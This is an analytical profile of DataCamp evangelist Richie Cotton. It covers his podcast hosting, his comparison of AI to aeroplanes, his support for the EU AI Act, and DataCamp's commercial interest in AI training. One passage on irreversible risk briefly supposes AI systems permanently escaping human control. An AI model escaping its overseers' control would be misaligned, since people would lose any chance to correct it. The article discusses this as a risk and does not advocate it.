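Cotton was DataCamp's data evangelist by November 2023 and its senior data evangelist by June 2026. He had not expected to move into evangelism but welcomed it. The promotion doesn't seem to have changed his work much. In 2024 he was hosting DataFramed, running the company's webinars and writing tutorials and cheat sheets, and his description of the job two years later was nearly the same.

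In 2023 Cotton belonged to a media team of four, which he compared to a band of musicians. It was close to the marketing department but independent of it. The team's results counted towards the top of the marketing funnel, the stage at which people first hear of a company and may start to consider buying. Cotton's own targets were for how much content he produced. Such targets are easy to check and largely within his control, but he could meet them without anyone becoming better at using data.

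The job also depends on knowing people. Many of his webinar guests come from technology companies, and Dave Reddy, the Big Valley Marketing host, came to know him because Reddy's agency represents such companies. Cotton built his LinkedIn following after joining DataCamp and had about 23,000 followers in 2026, but he called himself "more of a connector" than an influencer and said he ought to post more. He advised people starting their careers to send connection requests to a lot of famous people. He reasoned that many accept without thinking, and that after a couple of thousand connections, others assume the person must be worth knowing.

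Cotton says he aims to make people less frightened of data and AI, and hopes they will then enjoy learning and take some courses on DataCamp. In the 2023 interview he argued that everyone already has some skill with data and that an evangelist should build confidence by suggesting simple steps, at work or at home.

His favourite evidence for this is the weather forecast. Many people who tell him they are not "a numbers person" still use a forecast, which comes from a very complex model, to decide whether to wear a coat or take an umbrella. He thinks they already make decisions from data without realising it, and that what they mostly lack is confidence.

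The argument is right that people already weigh uncertain predictions when they make decisions. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 40% has weighed that chance against the nuisance of carrying it, and a shopkeeper deciding how much stock to order reasons in much the same way. But meteorologists have already done the difficult work, such as collecting the measurements, building the model and checking its record. People also find out within a day whether the forecast was right, so they learn roughly how far to trust it. A manager with a sales forecast for next year may wait months for that feedback, and may have to ask where the numbers came from before acting on them. Confidence might persuade the manager to open the spreadsheet, but judging the forecast takes the kind of knowledge Cotton taught in the third chapter of his regression course.

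## Hosting the DataFramed podcast and stated views on AI

Cotton does much of his evangelism on DataFramed, DataCamp's podcast of interviews with people who work in data and AI. The podcast also advertises the company. In the notes to one episode, DataCamp invites readers to buy data and AI training for their business.

### Three hosts

Hugo Bowne-Anderson created DataFramed and hosted it for two years. Adel Nehme took over, and Cotton later joined as a second host. The date of Cotton's first episode is uncertain, but he was co-hosting by March 2024, when Dan Turchin interviewed him for another podcast.

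Turchin (2024) credited Cotton and Nehme together with "over 150 episodes" in the notes to that interview, *Richie Cotton, Data Scientist & Co-host of the DataFramed podcast*. That figure is too high. Episode 154 had come out on 11 September 2023, so 150 is closer to a count of the whole series, including the years when Bowne-Anderson hosted it. Cotton's own total must be much smaller.

The episode numbers give a better idea of how much work the podcast involves. According to an episode list, DataCamp's *DataFramed* released number 113 on 14 November 2022. It released 41 more episodes in the next 43 weeks, up to number 154, or nearly one a week.

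It is also unclear whether Nehme was still co-hosting in late 2026. Nehme hosted episode 265, on the European Union's AI Act. In June 2026 Cotton told Big Valley Marketing that he hosts the podcast and mentioned nobody else, but he was only describing his own job in a couple of sentences.

### From data skills to AI risk

The podcast's subjects changed along with DataCamp's customers. In 2022, as part of a month-long campaign to promote data literacy, one guest explained why companies need people who can draw good charts. Episode 113, released about two weeks before ChatGPT, was about how organisations get better at using data.

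By the following September the podcast had turned to AI ethics, in *Building Ethical Machines with Reid Blackman, Founder & CEO at Virtue Consultants* (2023). The episode notes describe the safe and ethical use of AI as "potentially one of the most important collective efforts of this decade", but they are promotional and so poor evidence of what either host believed.

In DataFramed's *What You Need to Know About the EU AI Act*, Nehme interviewed Dan Nechita, EU director of the Transatlantic Policy Network. They discussed how the Act classifies risks, how companies can comply with it, how it fits with existing laws and what it requires employees to know about AI. Because Nehme conducted the interview, it doesn't include Cotton's opinion of the Act. Cotton gave that in 2026 as a guest on someone else's podcast.

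Cotton had discussed the ethics of AI publicly before, in a March 2024 conversation with Turchin about bias, transparency, privacy and how far data scientists are responsible for dealing with these issues. He also cited predictions that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, might arrive in the 2030s. Some leading AI researchers now expect it before 2030.

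In June 2026, Cotton focused instead on deaths, authoritarian government and the law. His views may have changed, or AI may have become more powerful and more widely used. The two interviewers also asked him different questions. He could easily believe both that data scientists should check their models for bias and that governments should restrict the most dangerous uses of AI.

### AI as an aeroplane

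In the Big Valley Marketing interview, Dave Reddy asked Cotton whether AI was a force for good, a force for evil or both. Cotton replied that it would most likely turn out like aeroplanes. Planes created new ways to die, in crashes and bombings, and he called their effect on the environment "kind of a terrible thing". But they also made business more efficient and brought the world together. Cotton has visited about 25 countries, which he called amazing personal enrichment. He thinks planes have done more good than harm and expects the same of AI, although he said that AI had already killed people in new ways and would do so again.

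His answer is more sober than one might expect from an evangelist, because he included deliberate killing as well as accidents and did not suggest that the deaths would stop. The comparison also suits a technology with many uses, since the same basic invention can carry tourists or bombs.

Its weakness is that people have mostly been able to learn from plane crashes. Reddy followed Cotton's answer with a quiz question about the first fatal crash. In September 1908, a propeller cracked while Orville Wright was demonstrating a plane to the US Army. Wright survived, but his passenger, Thomas Selfridge, died. Wright came back the next year with an improved plane, and the Army bought it. Aviation has worked in much the same way ever since, with investigators finding out why a plane crashed and manufacturers and airlines making changes that keep later passengers safer.

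Someone worried about irreversible harm would say that this process works only if people get another chance. A crash kills the people on board and perhaps some on the ground, but everyone else survives and can fix the fault. If people used AI to make a weapon that killed most of humanity, or if AI systems permanently escaped human control, nobody could try again with a better design.

Such a risk also changes how to weigh the good against the harm. Suppose a technology makes life better every year but carries a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that ends everything. Over 50 years, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Yet in any single year, an observer would most likely see only benefits and conclude that the technology was a force for good. The 1% is invented, and people disagree enormously about the real figure, but one can't tell from the good years so far whether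 the risk is worth taking.

Planes themselves are a partial example. Bombers carried the first nuclear weapons, and people can call aviation good on balance today partly because the superpowers never fought a nuclear war. Cotton was also judging planes more than 120 years after the first powered flight, but he had to guess how AI would turn out.

A technology can also be unfair, doing more good than harm overall while leaving some people much worse off. Aviation allowed Cotton to visit 25 countries, but many people who died in air raids had never been on a plane.

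In Cotton's defence, he was answering a broad question off the cuff, and his "most likely" leaves room for a worse outcome. He then argued for regulation. Aviation supports that argument, because strict rules on aircraft design, pilot training and accident investigation helped make flying safe. The history of flight is better evidence for regulating a dangerous technology than for expecting AI to turn out well.

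### Regulation and the EU AI Act

Reddy asked whether any part of AI development should slow down, or whether companies should keep innovating and leave the community to sort out the problems. Cotton said he was "quite in favor of regulations in general", perhaps because he used to work for the government. He agreed with critics of regulation that governments shouldn't slow innovation. But he said that when he questions these critics, they start to concede that a few rules might be sensible, at least for the really dangerous uses, and "somehow they end up reinventing" the EU AI Act.

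The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. Suppliers of high-risk systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, must assess and document the risks and allow for human oversight. Companies must also tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have extra duties.

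Cotton's story is a fair reply to anyone who opposes all regulation of AI. Most people would ban something if pressed, and an obvious way to do it is to make the law strictest where the danger is greatest. But many critics of the Act already accept this. They object to how it defines high risk, or to what the paperwork costs a small company. Someone could support a ban on social scoring and still think the rules on recruitment software are excessive. Cotton did not say whom he had questioned or discuss these details.

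His own list of what regulation should discourage included AI that leads to authoritarianism, causes deaths or has a bad influence on society. The last category could include almost anything, from addictive apps to bad television scripts, so he would need to narrow it considerably before anyone could write it into law.

Reddy then contrasted an American model of "do whatever you want" with a European one of slowing down a little, and suggested that Cotton obviously preferred the European one. This overstated the difference, since several American states had passed AI laws by then. Cotton more or less accepted that he preferred the European model. He attributed the difference between the two to Europe's many problems with authoritarian governments in the 20th century, which he said the US "hasn't quite experienced yet".

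Parts of the Act fit this explanation well. Europeans who remember secret police, or whose parents do, have good reason to fear a government that scores its citizens or follows them with cameras. The Act also tightly limits the police's use of live facial recognition in public places. But much of the rest resembles the EU's existing safety rules for products such as toys, lifts and machinery, which require manufacturers to show that a product is safe before selling it. Those rules have more to do with trade between member countries than with dictatorship. Money probably matters too. American companies develop most of the leading AI models outside China, so American politicians have more to lose by restricting them.

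### Using AI and selling courses

Cotton follows the rule "automate what you hate" and uses AI for marketing copy and project management boards. He told Reddy that AI writes the copy better than he does, and that he is glad to have it update the boards because he is "more of a force for chaos" than an organised person. DataCamp had recently switched to Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, and by Cotton's account was among its 1,000 biggest users. The company also builds much of its software with AI.

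Cotton said AI is supposed to save people work, but everyone he knew in the field looked exhausted after years of constant change, and he found it hard to keep up too. He thought tiredness was "the price of admission for living in interesting times".

Cotton's efforts to make AI less frightening also serve his job of drawing people to DataCamp's courses, since frightened people may well avoid them. But he has also given people a reason to buy courses that is at least a little frightening, telling Reddy that everyone now needs DataCamp or something similar and that "you've got to learn about this stuff or you fall behind".

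His support for regulation is weak evidence of independence from DataCamp's interest in wider AI use, because rules on AI cost a training company little compared with the companies that build high-risk systems, and may bring it customers. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires companies that supply or use AI to make sure their staff know enough about it, and a course is an easy way to show that they have tried. DataCamp was well placed to benefit, since it already trained staff at many large companies that do business in Europe. Turchin wrote in March 2024 that it had trained data teams at more than 2,500 companies, including 80% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue.

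Cotton's opinion may still be sincere. He attributed it to his work on chemical safety in a government laboratory, and someone with that background might well favour safety rules whoever employed him. But his employer has little to lose by his support for the Act, so his opinion deserves less weight than the same opinion from someone whose company had more to lose.
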